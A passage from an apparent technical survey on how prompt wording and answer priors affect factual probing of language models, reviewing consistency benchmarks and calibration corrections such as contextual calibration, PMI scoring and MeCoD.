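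Consistency is much lower on MyriadLAMA, at 16.8 percent for BERT-base and 17.1 percent for BERT-large. But on MyriadLAMA the models may answer with any word, the subjects' names vary as well as the templates, and the paraphrases are looser, so the lower figures don't mean that ParaRel missed most of the problem.

The format of the reply also affects measured consistency. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters had a consistency of 2.4 percent when its prompt contained only an instruction and the incomplete sentence, but it answered in one word, as instructed, in only 16 percent of cases. With four solved examples using the same template added to the prompt, it answered in one word in 92 percent of cases, and its consistency rose to 40.2 percent.

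Even the higher figures are hard to interpret. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 was right 82.1 percent of the time with four examples, but its consistency was 46.4 percent. If it is wrong on 17.9 percent of prompts, at most 35.8 percent of pairs can contain a wrong answer, so both answers are right in at least 64.2 percent. At least 17.8 percent of pairs therefore contained two correct answers that were counted as different. MyriadLAMA includes facts with several correct answers (John Lennon played both guitar and piano) and accepts alternative names for each answer, so some of the inconsistency it reports is harmless.

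### How much wording changes a score

In the 2022 study that introduced the causal graph, Cao and colleagues wrote at least five templates for each of 32 LAMA relations and tested four models. BERT-large's precision on "languages spoken" ranged from 3.90 to 65.44 percent, depending only on the wording. For BART-large, a model trained to restore damaged text, the range was 0.22 to 71.94 percent. The table shows average precision over all the relations with LAMA's template, the worst template and the best template for each relation.

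| Model | LAMA's template | Worst template | Best template |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 39.08 | 23.45 | 46.73 |
| RoBERTa-large | 32.27 | 15.64 | 41.35 |
| GPT-2 XL | 24.19 | 11.19 | 33.52 |
| BART-large | 27.68 | 16.21 | 38.93 |

These are extremes, and a tester can only pick the best template after seeing the correct answers. The best-scoring template may also be the one that tends to produce answers that fit LAMA best, as "X was born in ___" did for work location. Some templates probably fail because they don't make clear what kind of answer belongs in the blank. For example, BERT-large gave "town" as the birthplace of Sir Isaac Newton, but "London" when the prompt said just "Isaac Newton". Typed querying would prevent the answer "town".

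The ranking of the four models also depended on the template in 31 of the 32 relations (96.88 percent). Across four templates for the relation "owned by", three different models ranked first and three different models ranked last. Comparing models with one template per relation is therefore unreliable, at least for models this close in ability.

The name used for a subject also affected the answers. When Cao and colleagues tried up to five names for each subject, every model changed its answer for more than 60 percent of the facts on average. BERT-large gave Berlin as the birthplace of "Einstein" and Vienna as that of "Albert Einstein". Templates seem to matter more than names. On MyriadLAMA, BERT-base's consistency was 57 percent when only the names varied and 15 percent when only the templates did.

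### Averaging over prompts

To test their remedy of averaging each model's score over sampled templates and names, Cao and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of 20 relations, ranked eight models on each set, and counted how often the most common overall ranking appeared:

- with a randomly chosen template and names in each run: 5.5 percent
- with LAMA's original templates and names: 25.5 percent
- with the average over sampled templates and names: 68.5 percent

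Eight models can be ranked in 40,320 ways, so 68.5 percent is a high level of agreement. The gain varied by model. RoBERTa-large took its usual place in 56.1 percent of runs with LAMA's templates and 86.5 percent with averaging, while the figure for GPT-2 XL rose only from 74.2 to 77.8 percent.

Averaging over prompts makes the comparison of models more stable because the quirks of single prompts partly cancel out. It does not change any model's knowledge or its answer to a particular prompt. A stable ranking can still be wrong. Always testing the same relations with LAMA's own templates would give the same ranking every time, however unsuitable those templates were. Giving every prompt equal weight also remains an assumption, which the stability of the ranking does not justify.

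BELIEF, the benchmark that Zhao and colleagues built around MyriadLAMA, also averages over prompts. It picks a random prompt for each subject and relation, calculates the model's accuracy, repeats this 50,000 times and reports the mean and the spread. Averaging can change how two models compare. BERT-large and a variant trained by hiding whole words instead of word pieces have almost the same accuracy on LAMA-UHN's single templates, at 24.54 and 24.48 percent. When accuracy is averaged over MyriadLAMA's prompts, the variant scores higher, at 13.64 percent compared with 11.02 percent for BERT-large.

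Zhao and colleagues also measured how uneven the answer prior remains after averaging over templates. For each template, they replaced the subject with "N/A", a question mark and an empty string, and averaged the resulting probabilities. They then averaged these over all the templates of a relation and calculated the entropy-based bias level of the result. The earlier example for "instance of", in which the template "[Y] contains [X] as one of its elements" strongly favoured "science", comes from this experiment.

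However, the example is weak evidence that averaging corrects the bias. The entropy of an average is never lower than the average of the entropies, so combining templates can't raise the measured bias above their average. The measured bias would fall even if each template favoured a different wrong answer. The "science" template also doesn't mean "instance of". Science contains physics as one of its elements, so "science" may be a sensible answer to a different question.

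### Do the paraphrases mean the same thing?

Zhao and colleagues deliberately loosened the meaning of their templates to cover each relation from different angles. For place of death, MyriadLAMA includes "X spent the last years of life in ___", although people can die while travelling. For neighbouring countries, it includes "You can go through X to reach ___", which is also true of many countries that don't share a border.

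One of the researchers rated 200 templates from each set. A subject and object could fit the template without fitting the relation in 23 percent of the MyriadLAMA sample, 21 percent of the ParaRel sample and 78 percent of the LPAQA sample. For example, the blank in "X died in ___" could also hold a year.

BERT-base's consistency was 29 percent across templates that GPT-4 had reworded from the same hand-written original, compared with 11 percent across templates from different originals. Templates from different originals differ more in both sentence structure and meaning than rewordings of the same one, so the gap may have more than one cause.

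Even LAMA's templates can be too vague to serve as the standard. Yang and colleagues note that "X plays ___" does not specify that the answer should be a musical instrument. ParaTrex's paraphrases do specify this, so a model that gives them a different answer may just be responding to the extra information.

Hagström and colleagues looked for similar problems in their cleaned version of ParaRel:

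- In 12 of the 30 relations, the candidate answers overlap. The list for place of birth contains both "Glasgow" and "Scotland", and a model that gives one and then the other has not contradicted itself, but the scoring counts a mismatch.
- Six relations have templates that make awkward sentences, such as "Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh".
- Some answers lack an article, as in "Solar Mass is named after Sun".

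All the models Hagström and colleagues tested were less consistent where these problems occurred. They still think a good model should cope with mildly awkward language, since a person easily understands "died at Edinburgh". That is a reasonable standard for a product people rely on, but in a test of whether a model has learned a fact, the awkward sentences only add noise.

Some inconsistency remains even when the wordings are very close. Elazar and colleagues compared pairs of templates with the same sentence structure and vocabulary, which differ only in details such as tense or word order. BERT-large gave the same answer to both templates in 78.7 percent of these pairs, and in 67.5 percent of pairs that differed only in sentence structure.

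An experiment with Atlas suggests that missing knowledge doesn't fully explain inconsistent answers either. Hagström and colleagues gave the smaller version of Atlas the same relevant Wikipedia passages for every paraphrase of a fact. Its consistency rose only from 74 to 79 percent, so its answers still sometimes changed with the wording. When the passages were identical but irrelevant, consistency fell to about 60 percent.

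### Paraphrased questions in newer models

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, took more care to preserve meaning. They had GPT-4.1-mini paraphrase factual and mathematical questions and kept only paraphrases that passed two automatic checks for equivalence. Human judges agreed with the checks on 92 to 98 percent of a sample. The researchers then tested 13 models, including GPT-4.1 and versions of Qwen 3 with up to 32 billion parameters, using settings that removed random variation between runs.

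Average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 points. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3 percent with the original wording and 37.4 percent averaged over all wordings. Grades on individual questions were much less stable. Depending on the model and benchmark, the grade for the original wording differed from the most common grade across all wordings for up to 23 percent of questions. For up to 47 percent of questions, the grade varied across wordings.

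Agreement between these grades does not mean that the answers were consistent. Factual questions are graded correct, incorrect or not attempted, so two different wrong answers count as agreement, while a wrong answer to one wording and no answer to another count as disagreement. On SimpleQA, GPT-3.5's grade differed from its most common grade across wordings on 21.8 percent of questions. It got 9.1 percent right with the original wording and 6.8 percent by majority vote, so changes to or from a correct answer can explain at most 15.9 points. The remaining differences, at least 5.9 points, must be between wrong answers and no answer. *RoParQ* measures something narrower, how much a model's accuracy varies over three paraphrases of a question, so a model that gives three different wrong answers counts as perfectly consistent.

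When Lunardi and colleagues (2025) paraphrased existing benchmarks in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, models gave at least two different answers to between 15 and 30 percent of questions. Scores fell significantly, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. In contrast, Cao and colleagues found that rankings changed in almost every relation. One likely reason for the difference is that a LAMA template applies to every fact in a relation, so a bad one affects hundreds of answers. In a paraphrased benchmark, each question has its own wording, so good and bad wordings tend to balance out.

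According to *Hallucination-R1* (2026), a model that answers one wording correctly and fails on another may have the fact but be unable to recall it reliably. Faghih and colleagues similarly estimate how much a model could know by counting the facts it gets right with at least one paraphrase. This estimate can be generous. On MyriadLAMA, without examples, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 answered 34.3 percent of prompts correctly on average and 71.0 percent with the best template for each relation, while 87.6 percent of facts were answered correctly with at least one prompt.

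The model surely knows some of those facts, since four examples with the same template raised the average to 72.7 percent. But the more wordings a tester tries, the more lucky guesses the count includes. If a relation had 20 plausible answers and the model guessed independently at random for each template, 100 templates would produce at least one right guess for more than 99 percent of facts. Real guesses vary less than that, but templates with different answer priors can still produce the right answer by favouring different words.

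### Changing the language of the prompt

In *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models*, Fierro and Søgaard (2022) translated ParaRel and found that two multilingual models were about as consistent in English as English BERT, but considerably less consistent in other languages.

Munis, Yılmaz and colleagues (2025), in *FIBER*, tested whether the language of the prompt also biases the answer towards a country where people speak it. They gave prompts in English, Italian and Turkish to four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models ranked a list of candidate answers. When asked for Canada's official languages, for example, they ranked "Italian" higher if the prompt was in Italian and "Turkish" higher if it was in Turkish.

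The bias score measures how many of the answers linked to the prompt's language are in the model's top ten. It was above 0.5 in 31 percent of the topics, and between 0.86 and 0.93 for official languages, capital cities, the original languages of books and the languages that celebrities speak. Turkish prompts had a higher score than Italian ones in 83 percent of topics.

The high scores could reflect the prompt's language, an ordinary answer prior, or both. Italian is a widely known language and Rome a famous capital, so both might reach the top ten whatever the prompt's language. Munis and colleagues leave English out of the score because people speak it in many countries. Comparing these ranks with those of the same Italian answers in English or Turkish prompts would separate the two effects.

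*PolyFact* (2026) uses the same facts in every language, so any difference in accuracy should come from the language and not from the choice of facts. This design is better for comparing languages, but it can't show whether a model fails to recall a fact in Turkish or never learned it in a form it can use in Turkish. If models learn facts together with their wording, as Behnia and colleagues found in very small models, it becomes hard to distinguish knowing a fact from being able to express it in a given language.

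## Corrections applied when the model answers

A tester who can read a model's probabilities can try to remove the answer prior without retraining the model. Testers usually query the model with and without the subject, then prefer answers that become more probable when the subject is included. Methods differ in what they put in place of the subject and in how they combine the results of the two queries. These differences matter, since on LAMA one version raises scores and another lowers them.

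### Contextual calibration

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, developed the best-known correction for GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020. (This is a different Zhao from the one behind MyriadLAMA.) They studied prompts that contain a few solved examples before the question. GPT-3 tended to repeat answers that were frequent among the examples or close to the end of the prompt, and it favoured words that are common in its training text. Contextual calibration treats all of this as a single prior:

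1. Keep the prompt and its examples, but replace the test input with a text that has no content. Do this with "N/A", with a mask token and with an empty string.
2. Read off the probability of each possible answer in the three queries, scale each set to add up to 1, and average the sets.
3. For a real input, divide the probability of each answer by its average from step 2.
4. Scale the results to add up to 1 and choose the answer with the highest score.

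Given one negative and one positive film review as examples, GPT-3 assigned the input "N/A" a 61.8 percent probability of being positive. Suppose it then gives a real review 60 percent for "Positive" and 40 percent for "Negative". Dividing these by the corresponding probabilities for "N/A" gives scores of 0.97 and 1.05, so the corrected answer is "Negative". On a task with four news topics and no examples in the prompt, this correction raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 43.9 to 73.9 percent.

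### Calibrating open answers

On LAMA, GPT-3 could answer with any of about 50,000 tokens, whereas classifying news topics has only a short list of possible answers. Zhao and colleagues kept only the templates that end with the blank and replaced the subject with a placeholder, as in "N/A was born in". They corrected only the first token of each answer, which is enough for LAMA because its answers are single tokens.

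Division works badly with so many possible answers. Suppose that naming the subject raises an obscure town from 0.00001 to 0.001 and Detroit from 0.01 to 0.30. The ratio is 100 for the town and 30 for Detroit, so the town wins, although the model considers Detroit 300 times as likely. Zhao and colleagues found that subtracting the placeholder's probability gives higher accuracy for open answers:

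- score(o) = P(o|s,t) − P(o|t)

Detroit now scores 0.29 and the town about 0.001. Subtraction never gives an answer a score above its own probability, so very unlikely answers stay near the bottom. Dividing and subtracting always pick the same answer when there are only two and their probabilities add up to 1, but they can pick different answers when there are more.

The script that Zhao and colleagues released for LAMA, *run_lama.py*, limits the correction in two further ways. It considers only tokens among the model's most probable for the query. It also uses the smallest of the placeholder probabilities, whereas the paper describes an average, so the correction lowers a token's score much only if the model gives that token a high probability with every placeholder.

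The table shows GPT-3's accuracy on LAMA in percent, with the number of solved examples in the prompt.

| Examples | 2.7 billion parameters, before | After | 175 billion, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.0 | 22.7 | 23.5 | 30.1 |
| 1 | 29.7 | 31.6 | 48.9 | 49.0 |
| 4 | 35.8 | 37.4 | 62.0 | 61.8 |
| 8 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 63.8 | 63.6 |

The larger model gains 6.6 points without examples, but with them its score changes by only 0.1 or 0.2 points, much less than it varies between different sets of examples.

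The gain may vanish because much of it came from getting the right kind of answer. In ordinary text, "was born in" often comes before "the", "a" or a year. These words are also likely after "N/A was born in", so subtraction lowers their scores and lets a city come first. A single solved example that ends in a city also steers the model toward cities, and does so more effectively, raising the uncorrected score from 23.5 to 48.9. If so, calibration without examples has partly the same effect as typed querying. It may also correct object likelihood bias, since Zhao and colleagues note that GPT-3 often answered with common names such as "America" when the right answer was rarer. They did not separate the two effects.

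Answers were still heavily biased when the prompt included examples. With four examples, 50.2 percent of the smaller model's answers on a validation set repeated an example answer, but an example answer was correct for only 24.7 percent of the facts. At least a quarter of its answers were therefore wrong repeats, yet calibration raised its test score by only 1.6 points. This may be because the placeholder query doesn't reproduce the tendency to repeat, or because the correct answer was seldom ranked second.

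### Domain-conditional PMI

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, arrived at almost the same formula from another direction. When they asked GPT-3 for the most populous nation in North America, it ranked "USA" above "Canada", but it ranked "Canada" above "U.S. of A." The model divides its probability among all the ways to write an answer, so a rare wording gets little even when the answer is right. Their method compares each option with its own usual probability:

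1. Write a neutral prompt, usually the last words of the real one. For "The bar closed because", this is "because".
2. Compute the probability of each option after the real prompt and after the neutral prompt.
3. Choose the option for which the first probability divided by the second is highest.

The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) derived earlier, here within a "domain" that the neutral prompt sets. If contextual calibration divides by the same neutral query, the two methods rank answers identically. PMI scoring is easier to use when the options are whole phrases or change from question to question. The neutral prompt matters because GPT-2 and GPT-3 gave erratic estimates of an option's probability when they had no context.

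For the largest GPT-3, the method scored best or tied for best on 10 of 16 test sets. The table covers the sets with four options per question, where guessing scores about 25 percent. "Neutral prompt only" means choosing the most likely option after the neutral prompt, without using the question.

| Test set | Neutral prompt only | Uncorrected | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (endings for a passage) | 43.5 | 57.6 | 53.5 |
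| ARC Easy (school science) | 36.2 | 73.5 | 63.3 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 22.6 | 40.2 | 45.5 |
| RACE, middle school (English exams) | 22.5 | 55.7 | 55.7 |
| RACE, high school | 22.2 | 42.4 | 43.7 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 10.6 | 33.2 | 58.0 |

PMI scoring lowered scores on the two sets where the neutral prompt alone did much better than guessing, and raised them most on OpenBookQA, where the options that prompt favoured were usually wrong. This is expected from the label-shift rule, since dividing by the prior removes useful information when the prior favours the right answers. Holtzman and colleagues looked through the questions and found a similar explanation. Many correct answers in ARC Easy are stock phrases, and many wrong endings in HellaSwag are odd sentences even out of context.

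Holtzman and colleagues also tried to measure P(s|o,t) directly, which by Bayes' rule should give the same ranking as the ratio. In COPA, a test of cause and effect, they reversed the sentences so that the model scored one fixed sentence after each option. Across eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3, average accuracy was 71.9 percent for the uncorrected scores, 72.7 for the reversed sentences and 74.8 for PMI. They conclude that competition between wordings is the main reason uncorrected scores are low. The small gain from reversal supports this only weakly, though they point out that reversed sentences may also sound less natural.

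### Other estimates of the prior

Domain-context calibration, from *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, keeps the division but replaces the placeholder with 20 nonsense texts. It builds each text from random words in the test inputs, makes it as long as an average input, and averages the model's answers across all 20.

*Batch Calibration* corrects for the model's average probability for each answer across the real test inputs, and the tester can update this average as new inputs arrive. On a knowledge test, this correction assumes that the answers are roughly balanced. Suppose a model knows most of LAMA's musicians and correctly answers "jazz" for 70 percent of them. The batch average for "jazz" will be high, so the correction will push the model away from "jazz" for the musicians it is unsure about, even though "jazz" is the best guess for them.

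### Subtracting the template's vector

Xu and colleagues make their correction inside the network, just before the output layer. Their method changed BERT's answer for "Albanians" from "Christian" to "Muslim".

1. Query the model with the subject and save the final vector at the blank, v(s,t).
2. Replace the subject with a mask token, query again and save the vector at the same place, v(t).
3. Subtract the second vector from the first.
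4. Feed the difference to the output layer and choose the candidate with the highest score.

They contrast this with methods that adjust probabilities, and the corrected vector may have other uses, for example in comparing sentences. For choosing an answer, however, it is nearly the same as PMI scoring. The output layer is linear, so it multiplies the vector by a set of weights w_o for each answer and adds a constant b_o. The result is the answer's logit, L:

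- L(o|s,t) = w_o · v(s,t) + b_o

If the difference between the vectors goes in, the score becomes:

- w_o · (v(s,t) − v(t)) + b_o = L(o|s,t) − L(o|t) + b_o

A log probability is the logit minus a normalising term, which is the same for every answer to a given query. Leaving out these shared terms gives:

- score(o) = log P(o|s,t) − log P(o|t) + b_o

Without the constant b_o, this is the logarithm of the PMI ratio. BERT's output layer has such a constant for each word. The constant does not depend on the template, so part of the model's general preference for some words remains after the correction. Llama 2's output layer has no such constant, so the two methods produce the same ranking of single-token answers for that model.

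Most of LAMA's answers take several tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary, so Xu and colleagues repeat the subtraction for every token, adding the tokens generated so far to both queries. Choosing the best token at each step can lead to a different answer from scoring complete answers, because an early choice rules out every answer that starts differently. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) instead calibrates whole labels, for classification tasks with labels such as "card arrival" and "card delivery estimate".

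The table gives Xu and colleagues' P@1 before and after the correction, with typed querying throughout.

| Model and prompt | WIKI-UNI, before | After | LAMA, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, hand-written | 20.0 | 24.2 | 37.1 | 32.4 |
| BERT-base, LPAQA | 19.7 | 24.3 | 38.1 | 31.0 |
| BERT-base, AutoPrompt | 20.6 | 24.7 | 43.9 | 33.4 |
| BERT-base, OptiPrompt | 23.1 | 25.7 | 49.7 | 34.1 |
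| BERT-large, hand-written | 22.6 | 26.1 | 38.7 | 32.2 |
| RoBERTa-large, hand-written | 20.1 | 24.0 | 36.4 | 30.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, hand-written | 27.5 | 31.9 | 51.9 | 48.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, LPAQA | 26.4 | 30.9 | 49.2 | 48.0 |

Every combination of model and prompt tested gained on the balanced WIKI-UNI and lost on both LAMA and LAMA-UHN. The largest loss on LAMA-UHN was 16.7 points, for OptiPrompt with BERT-base.

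The gains on WIKI-UNI are the best evidence that object likelihood bias hides something the model has learned. Favouring common answers doesn't raise the score on a balanced test, so the extra 4 points must come from the subjects' names. For those facts, the name had made the right answer more likely, but not by enough to outrank the answer the model already favoured. The model could still have learned only an association between two names, since any answer that becomes likelier when the subject appears gets a higher ratio.

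### Inflated scores or useful base rates?

The losses on LAMA are harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues say the correction removes points the models had gained unfairly, because the answers the prompts favour happen to be common in the test. But the label-shift rule predicts the same losses for a model that uses accurate base rates sensibly, for example by guessing "jazz" for an unfamiliar musician.

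As evidence for their reading, Xu and colleagues examined the right answers that the correction turned into wrong ones. With AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt, up to about 90 percent of them were answers to which the model gives more than an even share of probability when the query names no subject. This follows almost automatically from the formula. Suppose the correction replaces a right answer c with a wrong answer o. Then c had the higher probability but o has the higher ratio:

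- P(c|s,t) > P(o|s,t)
- P(c|s,t) / P(c|t) < P(o|s,t) / P(o|t)

Both can hold only if P(c|t) is greater than P(o|t). So, apart from the effect of the constant b_o, the correction can replace a right answer only with one that has a lower prior. The right answers lost this way would mostly be favoured ones, whether the model had guessed them, inferred them from base rates or known them.

Their second piece of evidence is a test that drops every fact whose correct answer is among the k answers the prompt favours most. As k rises to 32, the correction goes from lowering scores on LAMA to raising them, with the gain reaching 10.8 points for LPAQA's prompts with BERT-base. At k = 32, only 47 percent of LAMA's facts remain for the hand-written and LPAQA prompts, and 35 percent for OptiPrompt.

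This filter selects the facts that the method helps. It drops facts whose correct answer is a favourite but leaves the favourites available as answers, so the model is wrong whenever it chooses one. On such a test, forbidding the 32 favourites could never turn a right answer into a wrong one. The gain shows that the corrected model often gives the right answer once it moves away from a favourite, but the results on WIKI-UNI had already shown this. The same objection applies when Xu and colleagues filter WIKI-UNI. With hand-written prompts, the uncorrected score falls from 20.0 to 14.5 while the corrected score stays fairly stable, and they conclude that the full WIKI-UNI underestimates the benefit.

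A better test would keep all of LAMA's facts but average accuracy over answers instead of facts, so that "jazz" counts as much as any other genre. One could also estimate base rates from a separate set of facts and put them back into the score, as the label-shift rule recommends. If the lost points returned, they would have come from base rates, not from individual facts.

For now, the view that these biases inflate scores is more convincing for tuned prompts than for hand-written ones. OptiPrompt learned its preferences partly from facts with a mix of answers similar to the test's, so it is fair to remove those preferences when testing what BERT learned in pre-training. Removing them cuts OptiPrompt's lead over the hand-written prompts on LAMA from 12.6 points to 1.7 with BERT-base, but only from 13.7 to 6.4 with BERT-large. The hand-written prompts had no such training, so the 4.7 points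 they lose with BERT-base probably came partly from sensible guesses based on BERT's pre-training text.

### Why one correction raises LAMA scores and another lowers them

Zhao and colleagues' correction raised GPT-3's zero-shot score on LAMA by 6.6 to 8.7 points, while Xu and colleagues' correction lowered every LAMA score they measured. The choice of model doesn't seem to explain the difference, since Llama 2 reads from left to right, as GPT-3 does, but lost 3.5 points with the hand-written templates. Model size doesn't seem to matter much either, since the gain was larger for the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 than for the 175-billion-parameter one.

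The set of allowed answers is a more likely reason. GPT-3 could answer with almost any word, so the correction had many answers of the wrong kind to remove. Xu and colleagues' models chose from a list that contained only answers of the right type, so the correction could only reorder the cities or religions on it, and preferring the common ones raises scores on LAMA.

PMI and vector subtraction also differ from Zhao and colleagues' version in that they compare ratios of probabilities, while Zhao and colleagues' version subtracts one probability from the other. Suppose the prior is 0.30 for "London" and 0.01 for "Detroit", and naming the subject raises the probabilities to 0.60 and 0.20. The ratio is 2 for London and 20 for Detroit, so PMI and vector subtraction choose Detroit. The differences are 0.30 and 0.19, so Zhao and colleagues' version chooses London. Their version therefore replaces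 a common answer less often when the model is fairly confident of it, which is usually an advantage on LAMA.

The two studies also used different placeholders and templates, and neither tested both rules on the same model with the same list of answers. Applying Zhao and colleagues' correction with typed querying would show how much of the gain depends on excluding words of the wrong type.

### Correcting part of the way

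A tester need not choose between the full correction and none. A weight α on the prior covers everything in between:

- score(o) = log P(o|s,t) − α log P(o|t)

Setting α = 0 gives the model's original ranking, and setting α = 1 gives the PMI ranking. In the earlier example with "Christian" and "Muslim", the answer changes once α exceeds about 0.36.

Under the label-shift rule, the best α depends on how closely the test's answers follow the model's prior. Suppose the share of each answer in the test is proportional to its prior raised to a power β, where β is 0 for a balanced test and 1 for a test that follows the prior exactly. The rule then gives α = 1 − β, so a partial correction is best when the test's answers lean the same way as the prior but less strongly. A partial correction would be a natural choice for LAMA, but finding the right α requires labelled facts with the same mix of answers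 as the test.

Wu, Wang and Rus (2025), in *MIMIC-SR-ICD11*, tried a range of values for the weight α in medical diagnosis. They had a language model rewrite hospital notes as patients' own descriptions of their symptoms, and ranked possible diagnoses by their probability with and without the description. In both models for which they varied α, results peaked near 1. Raising α from 0 to 1 roughly doubled the share of cases in which the right diagnosis ranked near the top.

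A smaller weight did not work best, even though some diagnoses are much more common than others, probably because the models' priors matched the real frequencies poorly. Wu and colleagues also divide each log probability by the number of tokens in the diagnosis, so their scores are not true probabilities and the rule may not hold exactly.

*Batch Calibration* has a version with one adjustable parameter, which the tester fits to labelled examples. It brought slight further gains.

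### When calibration makes answers worse

Most studies of these failures use classification or multiple-choice tasks, where the correction works the same way. On three sets of tweets, *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* reports that, with no examples in the prompt, contextual calibration lowered GPT-J's average macro-F1 (a score that gives every label equal weight) from 56.0 to 30.9, while domain-context calibration raised it to 65.9. The researchers chose these sets because the subject matter itself pushes the model towards one label, and a placeholder such as "N/A" can't reveal that bias.

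In *Beyond Performance*, Reif and Schwartz (2024) compared corrections on 279 tasks with ten models. Contextual calibration brought little or no gain on average and often made instruction-tuned models less accurate and more biased. Domain-context calibration helped when the prompt had few or no examples, but mostly failed for instruction-tuned models when it had eight or more. Reif and Schwartz got better results by estimating the bias from the model's predictions on the examples in the prompt, which are real inputs with known answers.

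*RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) shows that a placeholder can give a very poor estimate of the prior. In tests of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with two solved examples in the prompt, contextual calibration added 11.8 points on yes-or-no arithmetic questions but subtracted 9.5 to 14.0 points on the four subject groups of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. On the social science questions, the model's uncorrected choices among the letters A to D were almost even, and only 3.8 percent would have had to change to make them exactly even. After calibration, 38.6 percent would have had to change. The model is evidently biased toward some letters when the question is "N/A" but not when it is a real one, so the correction introduced a bias.

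Their own method subtracts each option's average log probability over 100 labelled questions with balanced answers. On the same MMLU groups, this method and batch calibration each changed accuracy by less than one point in either direction. A tester can therefore limit the damage by first checking whether the model's answers are skewed toward certain options, and by estimating the prior from real inputs.

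*Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (Guo and Yuan, 2026) studied more extreme cases, in which a model gives the same label to nearly every input. It tested five models with 8 or 9 billion parameters: Llama 3, Qwen3.5 and three diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens over several steps. With eight examples in the prompt, 45 of the 86 combinations of model and label words collapsed this way. Contextual calibration repaired 16 of them and a version of PMI repaired 4. Batch calibration balanced the answers in all 45 and restored accuracy in 36.

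In those 36, the model had already distinguished between the inputs, but a constant preference had hidden this. In the other nine, nothing useful remained after the correction. The test sets were balanced, which suits batch calibration, so it might do worse on a set like LAMA. Still, the comparison shows that a correction can fail because it estimates the prior poorly, even when a single constant could remove the bias.

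*TriCalRAG* (2026), a benchmark for finding the causes of computer faults, applies contextual and batch calibration in a separate experiment to test whether label bias explains the models' lopsided predictions.

### Effects on differently worded templates

Dividing by each template's own prior should remove one source of disagreement between paraphrases. Zhao and colleagues checked this on 15 wordings each for place of birth, place of death and headquarters. This calibration raised the average accuracy and the accuracy of the worst wording. They also report a smaller spread between prompts for film reviews, but do not claim this for LAMA.

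In Xu and colleagues' results, the correction brings the scores of the four kinds of prompt closer together. BERT-base's scores on LAMA range from 37.1 to 49.7 before the correction and from 31.0 to 34.1 after it. But two templates with the same accuracy can still give different answers to the same question, and neither study measured consistency as the share of template pairs whose answers match.

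A prior estimated for one wording seldom works for another. Bhatt and Ivanova took the correction for one prompt format and applied it to the same model and questions in another format. It kept at least 80 percent of the improvement in both bias and accuracy in only 10.4 percent of these cases. Moving the correction to another model of the same family worked just as rarely. A tester who compares many paraphrases needs a separate estimate for each, which takes at least one extra query per template.

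### Models that reveal no probabilities

Commercial assistants often return text without probabilities, and their answers may be whole sentences. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that calibration methods need a finite set of answers, so they don't fit tasks with free-form output. When answers are short and factual, a tester could estimate their probabilities by randomly sampling many replies to the same question and counting them, but an answer with a prior of 0.0001 would appear about once in 10,000 samples.

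Woodrow and Piech (2026), in *PromptNCE*, asked GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 to state the probabilities in words instead, and compared the resulting PMI with values from human data. One dataset records the first word that people think of after a cue, such as "push" after "shove". The model sees the cue and a few possible responses, plus "other", and states a probability for each. In a separate prompt, it estimates how common the response is across all cues.

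For Claude Sonnet 4, the rank correlation with the human values was 0.70 on word associations and 0.57 on emotions in online comments. When Woodrow and Piech replaced the model's estimates of the base rates with the real ones, the correlations rose to 0.88 and 0.65. The base-rate estimates were therefore the main weakness on these two datasets, but correcting them made almost no difference on a third, which had only three labels. Averaging repeated answers would probably not help much. In a check with a simpler prompt that showed one cue and one response at a time, the model's rankings were similar from run to run (a correlation of 0.86), but each agreed only moderately with the human data (about 0.43).

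A base rate stated by the model may be the wrong quantity for debiasing, even if it is accurate. Woodrow and Piech wanted to know how common a response is among people, but correcting object likelihood bias requires measuring how strongly the model itself favours an answer. A model could correctly state what share of people were born in London and still answer "London" far too often.

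## Corrections made by further training

The corrections described so far adjust the model's answers without changing the model. Researchers have also tried to remove the biases by further training, either by balancing the facts in the training data or by adding terms to the loss, the quantity that training reduces. They can also train the model to give the same answer to paraphrased prompts, which dividing by the prior does not guarantee.

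### Balancing the training facts

Wang and colleagues first tried undersampling. As described earlier, cutting back the two most common answers made the prior more even but slightly lowered precision. They attributed the drop to the smaller amount of data and designed MeCoD, which keeps all the facts. The table gives P@1 for both methods.

| Model and prompts | LAMA, original | Undersampled | MeCoD | WIKI-UNI, original | Undersampled | MeCoD |
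|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, P-tuning | 49.4 | 48.8 | 50.4 | 22.3 | 22.5 | 22.9 |
| BERT-base, prefix-tuning | 47.5 | 42.3 | 48.3 | 21.8 | 21.4 | 22.7 |
| RoBERTa-base, P-tuning | 44.8 | 42.5 | 46.8 | 19.2 | 19.4 | 20.5 |
| RoBERTa-base, prefix-tuning | 45.8 | 40.7 | 46.3 | 20.5 | 21.4 | 22.2 |

The drop probably occurs because the original prompts had learned which answers are common in LAMA, and undersampling took away some of that advantage. Lost data is probably not the main reason, because undersampling lowers the score by up to 5.2 points on LAMA but changes it by less than one point, usually upwards, on the balanced WIKI-UNI, with the same amount of training data in both cases. The label-shift rule predicts this pattern.

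### How MeCoD works

MeCoD trains the prompt vectors and a small extra network, while the language model stays frozen. For each training fact, it does the following:

1. Query the model with the subject and again with the subject masked.
2. Take the 300 highest-ranked answers to the masked query. A selector, which is a single trainable layer, decides which of them are relevant to the relation.
3. Reward even probabilities among the selected answers in the masked query.
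4. In the query with the subject, move the model's vector at the blank towards the vector of the correct answer and away from those of the other selected answers.

The total loss is:

- Loss = L_fact − 0.2 H + 0.1 L_contrast

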